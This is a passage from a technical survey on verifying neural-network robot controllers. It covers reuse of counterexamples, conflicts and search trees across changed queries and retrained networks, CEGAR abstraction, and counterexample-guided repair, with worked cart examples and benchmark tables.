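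Clement and colleagues also tested whether random states from the whole space could replace the trees. On the pendulum, random sampling led to a proof after about 1,930 training iterations, compared with about 1,560 for the trees. On the robot arm, random sampling had produced no proof after 5,000 iterations, while the trees needed about 2,130. Violations are presumably common enough in the pendulum's two dimensions for random sampling to find them, but not in the arm's six. The trees kept their advantage when alpha-beta-CROWN replaced the mixed-integer solver, but the researchers tried this only on the pendulum, and the difference was small for the smaller of two networks.

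These studies support searching for violations with a method that takes little compute, then using the verifier to find what the search misses. They differ on which search method to use, seemingly because their tasks differ. PGD was enough for Yang, Dai and colleagues' Lyapunov functions and worked well on digits, but it failed on ACAS Xu and the RoboRacer. None of the studies compares region sampling with worst violations or with certified training on the same task, so there is no overall ranking.

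### From certificate to racing car

The RoboRacer is a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. Its certificate uses four variables: the car's distance from its planned path, its heading error, and the free space on its left and right. Clement and colleagues used the certificate as a safety filter. At each step, an ordinary path-following controller proposes a steering command, and the filter predicts the resulting state. If V ≤ 0 in that state, the car executes the command. Otherwise, a backup controller steers the car towards the middle of the free space. The solver proved the two conditions for this backup controller, so within the model the car never leaves the certified region.

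They first tested the filter in a physics simulator with randomly placed obstacles, sensing errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. Over five runs, the path-following controller alone collided every time and the backup controller alone collided four times. The filter prevented all collisions and overrode 58% of the commands on average.

The backup controller had collisions even though the proof is about that controller. The verified model assumes that the free space on each side stays constant, but it changes as a car approaches an obstacle. The filter also brakes when the predicted state lies outside the certified region, and the proof doesn't cover braking. The path planner and the braking therefore contributed to the collision-free runs, along with the certificate.

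The team then put the same certificate on the physical car and drove it on a real track that was new to the system. In a run without obstacles, the car stayed close to its planned path. In a run with six obstacles, it steered around all of them, passing some on the left and others on the right, and returned towards the path. The team had no PGD-trained certificate for comparison because PGD training had timed out on this task.

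## What can be reused when the network stays the same and the query changes?

Engineers may ask whether a controller is safe for starting distances of up to 4 metres, then narrow the range, then change the safety rule. Some of what the verifier established for one query still holds for the next, but how much depends on how the query has changed.

A query is tighter than an earlier one if it concerns the same function f and its X and Y lie inside the earlier query's X and Y. Elsaleh and colleagues call the tighter query a refinement of the earlier, looser one. These terms can be confusing because Y contains the forbidden outputs. A stricter safety rule forbids more outputs, so it makes Y larger and the query looser.

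### Counterexamples and conflicts carry over in opposite directions

A counterexample x stays valid for any new query whose X contains x and whose Y contains f(x), because these are the only conditions a counterexample must meet. If the new query is looser, both conditions still hold. If it is tighter, the verifier has to check them, which takes almost no time if it has stored f(x).

For the original cart, with X = [0.5, 4] and next distances below 0.5 forbidden, the verifier found the counterexample d = 2. If the engineer now narrows X to [1.5, 4], the interval still contains d = 2, and the cart still hits the wall from there, so the old counterexample immediately shows that the new query fails too. It doesn't answer the query for [3, 4], which excludes d = 2 and contains no violation. It also doesn't answer the padded-wall query, which forbids only next distances below −0.1, because the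 next distance from d = 2 is 0.

A conflict stays valid for every tighter query. Suppose a verifier has shown that a certain combination of phases contains no counterexample for (X, Y). If a tighter query had a counterexample x with those phases, then x would also lie in X and f(x) in Y, so x would be a counterexample to the original query with the same phases, which the verifier has already ruled out.

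In the cart's search tree, "first neuron inactive" is a conflict for [0.5, 4], because the cart then stands still at a safe distance. The conflict also holds for [0.5, 1], so the verifier can skip every distance below 2/3 in that query. It does not hold for the looser query [0.25, 4], because at d = 0.3 the first neuron is inactive and the cart stands still when it is already too close to the wall.

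Reusing a conflict in the wrong direction can produce a false proof. The first neuron is inactive on all of [0.25, 0.6], so a verifier that kept the old conflict would discard the entire range and declare the cart safe, even though every distance below 0.5 is a violation.

| Earlier result | If the new query is looser | If the new query is tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Always valid | Valid if X and Y still contain it |
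| Conflict | May fail | Always valid |
| Proof that no counterexample exists | May fail | Always valid |

Some changes make a query neither tighter nor looser, such as changing the range from [0.5, 4] to [0.25, 3]. The verifier can still check old counterexamples directly. It could also split the new range at 0.5 and apply the old conflicts only to the upper part, which lies inside the old range.

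A complete proof already covers every tighter query, so the conflicts found along the way are useful only when the earlier query ended in a counterexample or a timeout. In the padded-wall example, the original counterexample, d = 2, doesn't carry over, but the conflict "first neuron inactive" does, so the verifier can assume that the first neuron is active. The lower bound on the next distance is then 0, which is above −0.1, so the rule holds. When it started from scratch, the verifier had to split the query and examine both cases.

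All of this requires f to stay the same, and for a closed loop f includes the robot's dynamics. If the cart gets larger wheels, f changes even though the controller's weights do not. The engineer would then have to rerun old counterexamples, and the proofs of the old conflicts would no longer apply.

### Recording and applying conflicts

In March 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues added the conflict rule to branch and bound. Whenever the verifier's bounds rule out a case, the program stores a conflict made up of the phases that define that case, unless it already holds a shorter conflict that covers the same case. Conflicts from a query that later times out are also valid, because each one records a case that the verifier had already ruled out.

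Each new query comes with a list of earlier queries whose conflicts it may reuse. The program loads those conflicts into a SAT solver, which checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. For example, the conflict "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive, neuron 3 active" becomes the condition that at least one of the three neurons must be in its other phase.

At each case in the search tree, the verifier first computes its usual bounds. If they don't settle the case, it passes the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver, with two useful outcomes:

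- The phases contradict the inherited conflicts. The verifier then prunes the case.
- The conflicts imply further phases. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, the conflict above forces neuron 3 to be inactive. The verifier adds this as a constraint and has one neuron fewer to split on.

A SAT solver can also combine conflicts, which a simple look-up cannot. Suppose one conflict rules out neurons 1 and 2 both being active, and another rules out neuron 1 being active while neuron 2 is inactive. The solver can then infer that neuron 1 must be inactive, which neither conflict implies alone.

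Elsaleh and colleagues say that the method works with any branch-and-bound verifier. They built it into Marabou, using a SAT solver called CaDiCaL.

### Three experiments with conflict reuse

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without reuse on three tasks. The last two columns give averages per task, and "effects" counts both pruned cases and implied phases:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Effects |
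|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a digit classifier, 1,000 images | 315.6 s; 160 solved | 233.5 s; 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Docking certificate, 491 queries | 84.1 s; 489 solved | 43.9 s; 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations for traffic signs, 70 images | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.14 | 2.30 |

The first task was to find each image's robustness radius, the largest change per pixel that can never alter the network's answer, to within 0.001. The program tries radii much as in a binary search, where a proof raises the lower bound on the radius and a counterexample reduces the upper bound. A smaller radius gives a tighter query, so for each query the program reuses the conflicts from every larger radius already tried.

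A counterexample rules out every radius large enough to include it. If the verifier tests a radius of 0.05 and finds a counterexample at a distance of 0.03, that counterexample rules out every radius from 0.03 upwards, so the program lowers the upper limit straight to 0.03.

Conflict reuse made this task 1.35 times as fast on average. It also let the program finish 25 more images within the time limit, although more than 800 of the 1,000 remained unfinished with or without reuse.

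The docking task is the most relevant to robotics. Elsaleh and colleagues ran the complete training loop for the spacecraft certificate of Mandal and colleagues and collected its 680 verifier queries. Marabou first tried each query for 5 seconds. If it timed out, the program split the query by halving the widest input range, then tried each half with a limit 1.5 times as long. It repeated this for up to 1,200 seconds in total. Each half is a tighter query than the whole, so it can reuse every conflict found before the timeout, which would otherwise be lost.

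The comparison leaves out 189 queries that needed no splitting, because reuse could not affect them. Each took at most 5 seconds, so including them would reduce the speed-up only from 1.92 to about 1.88. The two queries that timed out without reuse account for only about 5 of the 40 seconds saved per query, even if each is counted as saving the full 1,200 seconds. Reuse cuts the total time for the 491 compared queries from about 11.5 hours to 6.

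In this experiment, conflicts passed from a region to its subregions within a single query, but not from one training round to the next, because retraining changes the weights and therefore f. Verification of each new certificate therefore started without any conflicts, and the halved time came from making each verifier call more efficient.

It is surprising that so few effects saved so much time, perhaps because pruning one case near the top of a search tree can remove thousands below it. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it could add and remove constraints without encoding the network again for each query. They do not report how much time this change saved by itself, so it is not entirely clear how much of the saving came from conflicts.

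In the third task, the program looked for a small set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification of a traffic sign, whatever the other pixels contain. It frees a group of pixels and uses the verifier to check whether the classification could change. If the verifier finds a change or runs out of time, the program fixes some of the pixels again. This makes the query tighter, so conflicts carry over. If the verifier proves that the classification can't change, the program frees other pixels, and the conflicts from the successful query no longer apply.

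Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable conflicts, and reuse made the final explanations for those images just 0.5% smaller. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, which Elsaleh and colleagues attribute to the overhead of recording conflicts. After that, the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner.

The gains were largest for long sequences of queries in which each query was tighter than the one before. All three experiments compare Marabou only with itself, so they don't test whether Marabou with reuse would beat a faster verifier that starts afresh on each query.

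### Shorter conflicts exclude more cases

Elsaleh and colleagues store every phase on the path to a discarded case, including phases that the proof did not need. Suppose the cart's verifier had split on the second neuron first and then discarded the case in which both neurons are inactive. It would record both phases. But if a and b are the outputs of the two neurons, the next distance is d − a + b, and the proof needs only three facts:

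- a = 0, because the first neuron is inactive;
- b ≥ 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number;
- d ≥ 0.5, because of X.

Together they imply that the next distance is at least 0.5, whether the second neuron is active or inactive. "First neuron inactive" is therefore a conflict by itself. In a network with n neurons, a conflict of k phases excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations, and this number doubles each time the program removes an unnecessary phase from the conflict.

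Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, automate this step. Their verifier, also called PICID, combines Marabou with CaDiCaL. When Marabou rules out a case, it can supply a list of weights as proof. If we multiply the query's equations by these weights and add them up, the result contradicts the known bounds on the variables. Only bounds on variables that remain in the sum matter. PICID traces each of these bounds to its origin:

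- A bound from the original query adds nothing to the conflict.
- A bound from a split adds that phase.
- A bound that the verifier derived along the way has its own proof, which PICID analyses in the same manner.

PICID uses the resulting conflicts within one query. They meet the same definition as those of Elsaleh and colleagues, so they should also be reusable in tighter queries, but neither team has tested this. To choose the next split, PICID uses Marabou's own rule alongside one from SAT solving that favours variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues list a similar use of conflicts as future work.

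If rounding leads a verifier to record a false conflict, every query that reuses that conflict may miss a real violation. PICID reduces this risk by writing a proof for each conflict, which a separate program checks with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed this check. PICID gave an unsound answer to one query, and the proof mechanism identified steps that might have caused the error. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing.

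### Reusing the search tree when queries get looser

An engineer who widens the range of starting states step by step cannot reuse conflicts, because each query is looser than the last. The same difficulty arises with images in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026). Its program, FAVEX, lets increasingly many pixels vary by a fixed amount and checks each time whether the classification can change. Every pixel that passes the check remains free to vary, so X usually grows.

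FAVEX stores the leaves of the search tree, the cases where the search stopped splitting. The next search starts from those leaves and computes a new bound for each. For the cart, a complete tree has three leaves: first neuron inactive, both neurons active, and only the first active. On the looser query [0.25, 4], the verifier would recompute the first leaf's lower bound, which drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and find violations such as d = 0.3.

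Reusing the splits is sound whether the new query is looser or tighter. Each split covers both phases of a neuron, so the leaves together cover every possible input. The verifier does not assume that any leaf is safe, so reuse saves only the work of reaching the leaves.

That limits the gain. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 cases above them, so starting from the leaves avoids slightly less than half of the bounds. If the new query needs the same splits, and if bounds take up most of the time, the search can be at most about twice as fast. The results of De Palma and colleagues on small networks are close to this limit. All times are averages per image, in seconds:

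| Network | Images | No reuse | Leaves | Leaves and starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 50 neurons | Traffic signs | 476.6 | 275.5 | 55.4 |
| Two layers of 50 neurons | CIFAR-10 | 197.6 | 110.9 | 25.1 |
| About 24,600 ReLUs | Digits | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 |
| About 24,600 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 |
| About 230,000 ReLUs | Digits | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 |
| About 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 |

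(CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The averages cover 100 images for the small networks, ten for the middle ones and only three for the largest. The larger networks also had a slightly different kind of explanation to compute.)

Reusing stored leaves made runs on the small networks 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast but gave no clear gain on the larger ones. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Old leaves can also slow the search, because the verifier has to process all of them when a few new splits might be enough. On the digits with the middle network, the full program took 613 seconds when it kept at most 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit. FAVEX therefore discards the leaves when there are too many. It also discards them after a timeout when it is adding pixels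 one at a time, since the same leaves would probably cause another timeout.

The last column of the table shows a second kind of reuse. Each time FAVEX searches for a counterexample, it keeps the input that came closest to changing the classification. For the next query, it fixes the previously free pixels at their values in that input and varies only the newly freed ones. It runs 128 short gradient searches in parallel from different points in this much smaller space. The saved input works as a starting point even if the earlier search failed. Reusing it is also safe whichever way the query changes, because the verifier accepts a counterexample only after running the network on it.

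On the small networks, this saved about as many seconds as the leaves had. Because the program was already faster, the same saving made it another four to five times as fast. On the larger networks, it also helped with digits, but hardly at all with CIFAR-10. The complete program also stops testing pixels in groups once a single pixel fails. This cut the small-network times to 30.5 and 13.9 seconds, making the program about 14 to 16 times as fast as the version without reuse.

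De Palma and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Of the networks they tested, the small ones are closest in size to the docking controller, which had two layers of 20 neurons. Leaf reuse therefore seems more promising for such controllers than the results on large networks suggest. Nobody appears to have tried leaf reuse on a robot whose range of starting states grows.

### Shrinking the region within one run

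Some series of queries are avoidable. Engineers with a Lyapunov function V usually want the largest threshold for which the stability proof succeeds. They commonly search for it by bisection, in which the verifier tests a threshold, then repeatedly tries a higher or lower one depending on the last result. Each test is a new verification run.

Suppose an engineer wants the largest c for which the original cart is safe after one step from every distance between 0.5 and c. The answer is c = 1. Bisection tests 2.25, then 1.375, then 0.9375, and needs nine queries to come within a centimetre of the answer. Each query includes the distances from 0.5 to 2/3, which the verifier could have proved safe once.

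In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the threshold during a single run. On the cart, the run would start with c = 4. When it finds the counterexample d = 2, it lowers c to just below 2. If it next finds d = 1.2, it lowers c to just below 1.2. Once it has proved the stretch from 0.5 to 2/3 safe, it never has to check that stretch again.

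Their method uses two thresholds, because a trained V is rarely exactly zero at the resting state and small violations near that point are unavoidable. For a robot in continuous motion, where F(x) is the rate of change of the state, the verifier has to prove that V falls throughout a band:

∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂.

It must also prove that no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ leaves the box under study. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

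The verifier uses input splitting to divide the region into smaller boxes. Among the boxes it can't verify, it picks the one with the worst bound and searches there for a counterexample. This search is more likely to succeed than one over the whole region, so it can find violations that training missed. If the verifier finds a counterexample where V equals v, it moves the nearer threshold just past v, either raising c₁ or reducing c₂. The run succeeds when no unverified boxes remain and fails if the two thresholds meet.

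Each adjustment shrinks the band, so the new query is tighter than the old one, and boxes that the verifier has already proved stay proved for the same reason that conflicts carry over. However, a single counterexample removes every state on one side of it. In the cart example, a counterexample at d = 2 also removes the safe distances from 3 to 4. With two thresholds, a violation in the middle of the band leaves either a much smaller c₂ or a much larger central set in which V need not fall. In Li and colleagues' reported examples, the central set was less than 0.1% of the whole region.

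A very thin band is enough to prove that the robot never leaves the set V ≤ c₁, but not that it comes to rest. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the team could not verify the full stability condition, but they proved that the quadrotor stays in the set, using a band only 0.00001 wide.

Li and colleagues report that their verifier was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal on systems with two state variables, though the times they list give a slightly wider range, starting at about 30. On one oscillator, the time fell from almost 11 hours to 4 seconds. How much time was saved by adjusting the thresholds is unknown, because the comparison is between two different verifiers. The team also gave alpha-beta-CROWN tighter bounds for the derivatives of V and did not run the same tool with bisection.

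## What can be reused when the network itself changes?

Engineers retrain a controller to correct its behaviour, and they prune or quantise it, usually to make the network faster or smaller. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. All three change the function f that the network computes. Every old proof and conflict is about the old f, so none carries over automatically, however small the change looks.

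A small change to a controller's weights can make a proved property false, as the gentler cart shows. Its controller, u(d) = ReLU(0.5d − 0.25), never brings the cart closer to the wall than 0.5 metres. If an engineer quantises the weights to multiples of 0.5 and −0.25 becomes 0, the cart covers half its distance to the wall at every step, so it moves from d = 0.6 to 0.3. Every starting distance below 1 metre is then a counterexample, although the proof was correct for the original controller.

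### Old conflicts and old counterexamples

Suppose retraining turns the original cart's controller into

u(d) = ReLU(d − 2.5) + 2 ReLU(d − 1).

The new controller has the same arrangement of two neurons as the original. For the original, the verifier recorded the conflict "first neuron inactive", because the cart stood still at a safe distance whenever that neuron was inactive. But the first neuron was inactive only below 2/3 of a metre in the original, and it is inactive below 2.5 metres in the new controller. The second neuron can also now move the cart by itself. At d = 2 the first neuron is inactive, yet the cart moves 2 metres and hits the wall. A verifier that kept the conflict would discard every distance below 2.5 metres, including the violations between 1.5 and 2.5.

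The engineer can recheck the old counterexample, d = 2, with only one run of the new controller. The run gives d' = 0, so d = 2 is still a counterexample and the new controller is unsafe. A safe result would have shown only that the new controller is safe at that distance, as with the stored counterexamples in a CEGIS loop. When the counterexample is a trajectory, the engineer has to run a new simulation from its initial state, because the new controller may take the robot through different states.

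Some proofs survive because they never referred to the network, such as the one behind VerSAILLE's control envelope.

### Starting from the old search tree

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that a network and a slightly altered version of it usually need similar splits. Their tool, IVAN, starts the new search at the leaves of the old search tree, as FAVEX does when the query changes. It recomputes each leaf's bound with the new weights and splits further where necessary.

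This is sound whatever the new weights are, because every neuron is still either active or inactive, so the leaves still cover all of X. Whether a leaf is safe depends on the weights, so IVAN must check each leaf again. On the retrained cart, the leaf "first neuron inactive" now covers 0.5 to 2.5 metres, and its lower bound on d' drops from 0.5 to −0.5. The verifier runs the controller at d = 2.5, confirms the collision and stops. The two networks must have the same architecture, because a split on a neuron can't be applied to a network that lacks that neuron.

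If the old proof had some room to spare, the old tree may be enough without any new splits. Ugare and colleagues prove this for changes to the last layer, provided that the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) is at most

|L| / (‖C‖ · η).

L is the lowest margin bound among the leaves, C is the vector that converts the network's outputs into the margin, and η is the greatest length of the last hidden layer's output vector. In the padded-wall example, the lowest leaf was 0.1 above the limit, and the two neurons output at most 5 and 2. That makes η about 5.4 and the permitted change about 0.018, so changing a single output weight by 2% could exceed it. Retraining usually also changes the earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

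On a safe query, starting from the leaves saves at most about half the bounds, as it did for FAVEX. IVAN is designed to save more by shrinking the tree. It scores each split by how far the lower bound rose in the case that gained less. On the original cart, splitting on the first neuron raised the bound from −1/7 to 0.5 in one case and to 0 in the other, so the score is 1/7. Splitting on the second neuron then left the bound at 0, so that split scores zero.

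IVAN removes splits that score below a chosen threshold. Of the two branches under a removed split, it keeps the one whose bound rose less, since that branch is more like the undivided case. It then applies that branch's later splits to the whole undivided case, so the leaves of the smaller tree still cover every input. When the new search needs more splits, IVAN also gives priority to neurons that scored well in the old one. In the paper's four-neuron example, a fresh search computes nine bounds, a search that starts from the old leaves computes five, and one that starts from the pruned tree computes three.

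Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on quantised image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons. The table shows how many times as fast the verifier became, measured by total time on the queries that it could also finish without reuse:

| Network | 16-bit weights, old leaves only | 16-bit weights, full IVAN | 8-bit weights, old leaves only | 8-bit weights, full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
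| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and IVAN helped less with 8-bit rounding in every row. Reusing the old leaves alone helped little for the 8-bit networks, so most of the benefit came from choosing better splits. The saving in bounds cannot fully explain the 2.51. Some of those queries may have been unsafe, and a search that starts at the leaves can reach a counterexample sooner.

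Hard queries accounted for most of the time saved. In the best case, pruning cut the tree from 345 cases to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy queries became slightly slower because storing the tree took time. These results combine safe and unsafe queries.

On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights. For these networks, the verifier split the input ranges instead of the neurons. A box of inputs contains the same states after the weights change, but a neuron's phase can cover quite different ones, as it did on the cart. Splitting the inputs may therefore have made the old tree a better guide, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

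Reuse can also slow verification. When Ugare and colleagues altered every weight in the image classifiers at random by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh search. At 10%, it was slower than a fresh search on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

### Visiting the likeliest violations first

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang et al., 2025) starts from the same leaves as IVAN but visits them in a different order. Its tool, Olive, begins with the deepest leaves and, among equally deep ones, with the leaf that had the lowest bound in the old search. Fewer neurons need to be approximated at a deep leaf, so a candidate counterexample found there is more likely to be real. A low bound suggests that the old network came close to a violation. Oliva, the similarly named method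 for a single network, uses the same two signs.

Olive also has a balanced version, which spends some of its time on less promising leaves in case the old tree is misleading. Both versions are sound because they declare a network safe only after proving every leaf. In the paper's small example, a fresh search computes six bounds before it finds a counterexample, IVAN computes three, and Olive computes one.

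Zhang and colleagues altered five image classifiers, either quantising the weights to 8 bits or pruning 0.1% to 12% of them, and ran 1,445 robustness queries on the 15 resulting networks. IVAN was on average 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, depending on the network. Olive was 1.7 to 7.5 times as fast as branch and bound on 13 of the networks, and about 15 and 35 times as fast on the other two, both digit classifiers with 12% of their weights pruned.

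Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on unsafe queries for all five classifiers. On safe queries, where the order of visits makes little difference, the two tools took about the same time. An engineer who expects the retrained controller to be safe would therefore gain little by switching from IVAN to Olive. Across all 15 networks, IVAN also solved 105 of the queries on which ordinary branch and bound had timed out, compared with 78 for the greedy version of Olive and 85 for the balanced one.

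The choice of queries favoured reuse, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of the permitted image changes until the old search tree was reasonably large, mostly between 100 and 500 cases. Both reuse tools beat alpha-beta-CROWN in most comparisons, but the experiments ran on CPUs, and that verifier gets much of its speed from GPUs.

The similarity of the two networks matters more than the choice between IVAN and Olive. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, both tools were faster than a fresh search when pruning removed up to 3% of the weights. At 7%, they were about 14 times slower on one classifier and 8 times slower on the other, and at 12% they were 50 and 33 times slower. The digit classifiers tolerated 12% pruning, so no single limit applies to every network, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to recognise a sufficiently similar network to future work. Until then, an engineer could run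 a fresh search alongside the reused one and accept whichever finishes first. This at most doubles the computation and avoids the worst slowdowns.

### Simplifying a network on purpose

After retraining, nobody knows in advance how the new outputs will compare with the old ones. CEGAR avoids this problem by merging neurons in the original network to build a smaller, "abstract" network whose output is never lower than the original's for the same input. If the rule forbids outputs above some limit and the abstract network obeys it, so does the original. After a spurious counterexample, the program splits a merged neuron back into its parts and checks the resulting larger network.

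Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons:

N(x) = 3 ReLU(10x) + 4 ReLU(x).

Raising either neuron's value raises the output, so the program may merge them. It keeps the larger incoming weight, 10, and adds the outgoing weights, 3 and 4:

N'(x) = 7 ReLU(10x).

(For neurons that lower the output, it keeps the smaller incoming weight. It never merges neurons of opposite kinds.)

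Suppose x lies between 20 and 21 and the rule forbids outputs above 800. The original network obeys the rule, because its output is at most 714. The abstract network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, so the verifier reports a counterexample. This counterexample is spurious, because the original network outputs only 680 there. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, which the program then has to verify anyway, so trying to simplify it only added time. If the limit had been 1,500, verifying the abstract network would have been enough, because its output never exceeds 1,470.

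In larger networks too, heavy merging makes each query faster but produces more spurious counterexamples, each of which leads to another query. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of spurious counterexamples by changing the limit along with the network. In the example, N'(x) exceeds N(x) by 36x, which is at least 720 on this range. If N(x) ever exceeded 800, then N'(x) would exceed 1,520. N'(x) never exceeds 1,520, so the verifier can prove the original rule on the merged network after all.

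This method, CEGARETTE, finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, while ordinary neuron merging finished 1,618. On the ACAS Xu networks alone, CEGARETTE finished 851 and ordinary merging finished 397. Among the ACAS Xu queries that both methods finished, however, ordinary merging was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115. CEGARETTE also finished fewer queries than ordinary merging on one of the three digit classifiers.

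A program can also keep every neuron and simplify the ReLUs, as linear bounds do. In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) use an input that comes close to a violation to decide which neurons matter most, then treat those neurons exactly in a second pass. This did not outperform their original algorithm in their ACAS Xu experiments, so a spurious counterexample isn't necessarily a good guide to what needs refining.

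### Carrying excluded cases into the refined network

Ordinary CEGAR verifies each refined network from scratch. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes a method that lets the verifier skip some of the cases it has already excluded.

In the example, the rule forbids outputs above 14. The verifier first proves that the abstract network never breaks this rule when a certain merged neuron is active. With the neuron inactive, it finds an input for which the abstract network outputs 16, but the original network outputs 9 for the same input. The program therefore splits the merged neuron in two. In the refined network, the verifier can skip every case in which both restored neurons are active.

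Suppose such a case did contain a violation. The merged neuron has the larger of each pair of incoming weights, so its input is at least as large as that of either restored neuron. If both restored neurons are active, so is the merged one. The abstract network's output is also at least as high as the refined network's, so the same input would cause a violation in the abstract network with the merged neuron active, which the verifier has already ruled out. For neurons that lower the output, the reverse applies. If the verifier excluded "inactive" for the merged neuron, "both inactive" is excluded after the split.

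This resembles the rule for tighter queries, because every violation of the refined network is also a violation of the abstract one. But here a conflict can contain phases of many neurons, and the same input can put a neuron into different phases in the two networks. Elboher and colleagues therefore allow the verifier to use an exclusion only under these conditions:

- The verifier has made the same splits in both networks for all neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in the same layer.
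- The phases of the restored neurons match the excluded phase of the merged neuron.
- In all later layers, the verifier has set every neuron that raises the output to active and every neuron that lowers it to inactive.

Merging can only increase the values of later neurons that raise the output and decrease the values of those that lower it. The phases in the last condition are therefore the ones certain to be the same in both networks. This condition is hard to meet because the verifier must fix the phase of every later neuron before it can skip anything.

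Elboher and colleagues added the method to Marabou and ran it on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of two hours each:

| | CEGAR alone | With residual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 125 | 102 |
| Solved by this version only | 5 | 28 |
| Faster by more than 5 seconds | 119 | 188 |
| Average number of cases visited | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The gain is modest, and most queries were ties. Recording and checking the exclusions took an average of 82 seconds out of a mean running time of 885 seconds, which explains why the method was sometimes slower. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, while ordinary CEGAR can use any unmodified verifier.

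It is uncertain how well the baseline in these studies, ordinary neuron merging, performs. Elboher and colleagues report that it timed out on 116 of 900 robustness queries for ACAS Xu. Cohen and colleagues report 501 timeouts, also with 20 robustness properties, 45 networks and a two-hour limit. Different hardware or settings may explain the difference, but the gains in the two papers are not comparable. Both papers also compare their methods only with earlier CEGAR methods. The ACAS Xu results of the 2026 contest suggest that a fast verifier may not need CEGAR on networks of this size, although the contest used different queries and hardware.

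### How close the tests come to robot controllers

None of these experiments tests a robot controller in a closed loop. Olive was tested only on image classifiers, residual reasoning only on ACAS Xu, and IVAN and CEGARETTE on both. The ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, are the closest to robotics, but the queries concern only the advice a network gives at one moment, not the aircraft's subsequent motion.

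The spacecraft docking study would be a natural test for IVAN. Its networks kept the same architecture from round to round, and retraining used a low learning rate, so successive networks may be similar enough for the old search trees to help. But neither IVAN nor Olive has results for this kind of training loop.

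## How can a controller that fails verification be repaired?

The action that makes a crash unavoidable can come several steps before the crash. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, a car 15 metres behind another and closing at 50 metres per second can still brake in time. If it holds its speed for one more 0.1-second step, no action can prevent the crash, even though it is still a few steps away. A repair that blocks only the last action before the crash therefore cannot prevent it. The states from which a violation is unavoidable form the losing set.

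Retraining can correct earlier actions, but changing one weight may alter the controller's behaviour in many states, including those where it was already right. Retraining also usually relies on gradient descent, which cannot guarantee a safe result, according to *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023). The algorithm in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) tries to preserve correct behaviour during repair. It divides the starting states into regions, repairs the failing regions one at a time by randomly changing the weights, and tries to protect regions that already work. It judges each change on sampled states because verifier calls take a lot of computation, so a protected region may still fail verification at the end.

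### When the repair loop ends

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between two optimisation problems. Let θ stand for the network's weights and J(θ) for the cost of a repair, such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights. Let s(θ, x) be the satisfaction function at input x. With N stored counterexamples, the learner solves

minimise J(θ) subject to s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

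The verifier then minimises s(θ, x) over all x in X. If the minimum is zero or more, the loop stops. Otherwise, it adds the minimising input to the list.

If the loop stops, its result is also optimal. The final network obeys the rule on all of X, and it has the lowest cost among networks that obey the rule at the stored inputs alone, so no network that obeys it everywhere can cost less. (If the learner finds only a local minimum, the result is only locally optimal.) Whether the loop always stops depends on the model, as Boetius and colleagues showed for linear rules on the first two rows below and for neural networks on the last:

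| Model | Input set X | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | No |

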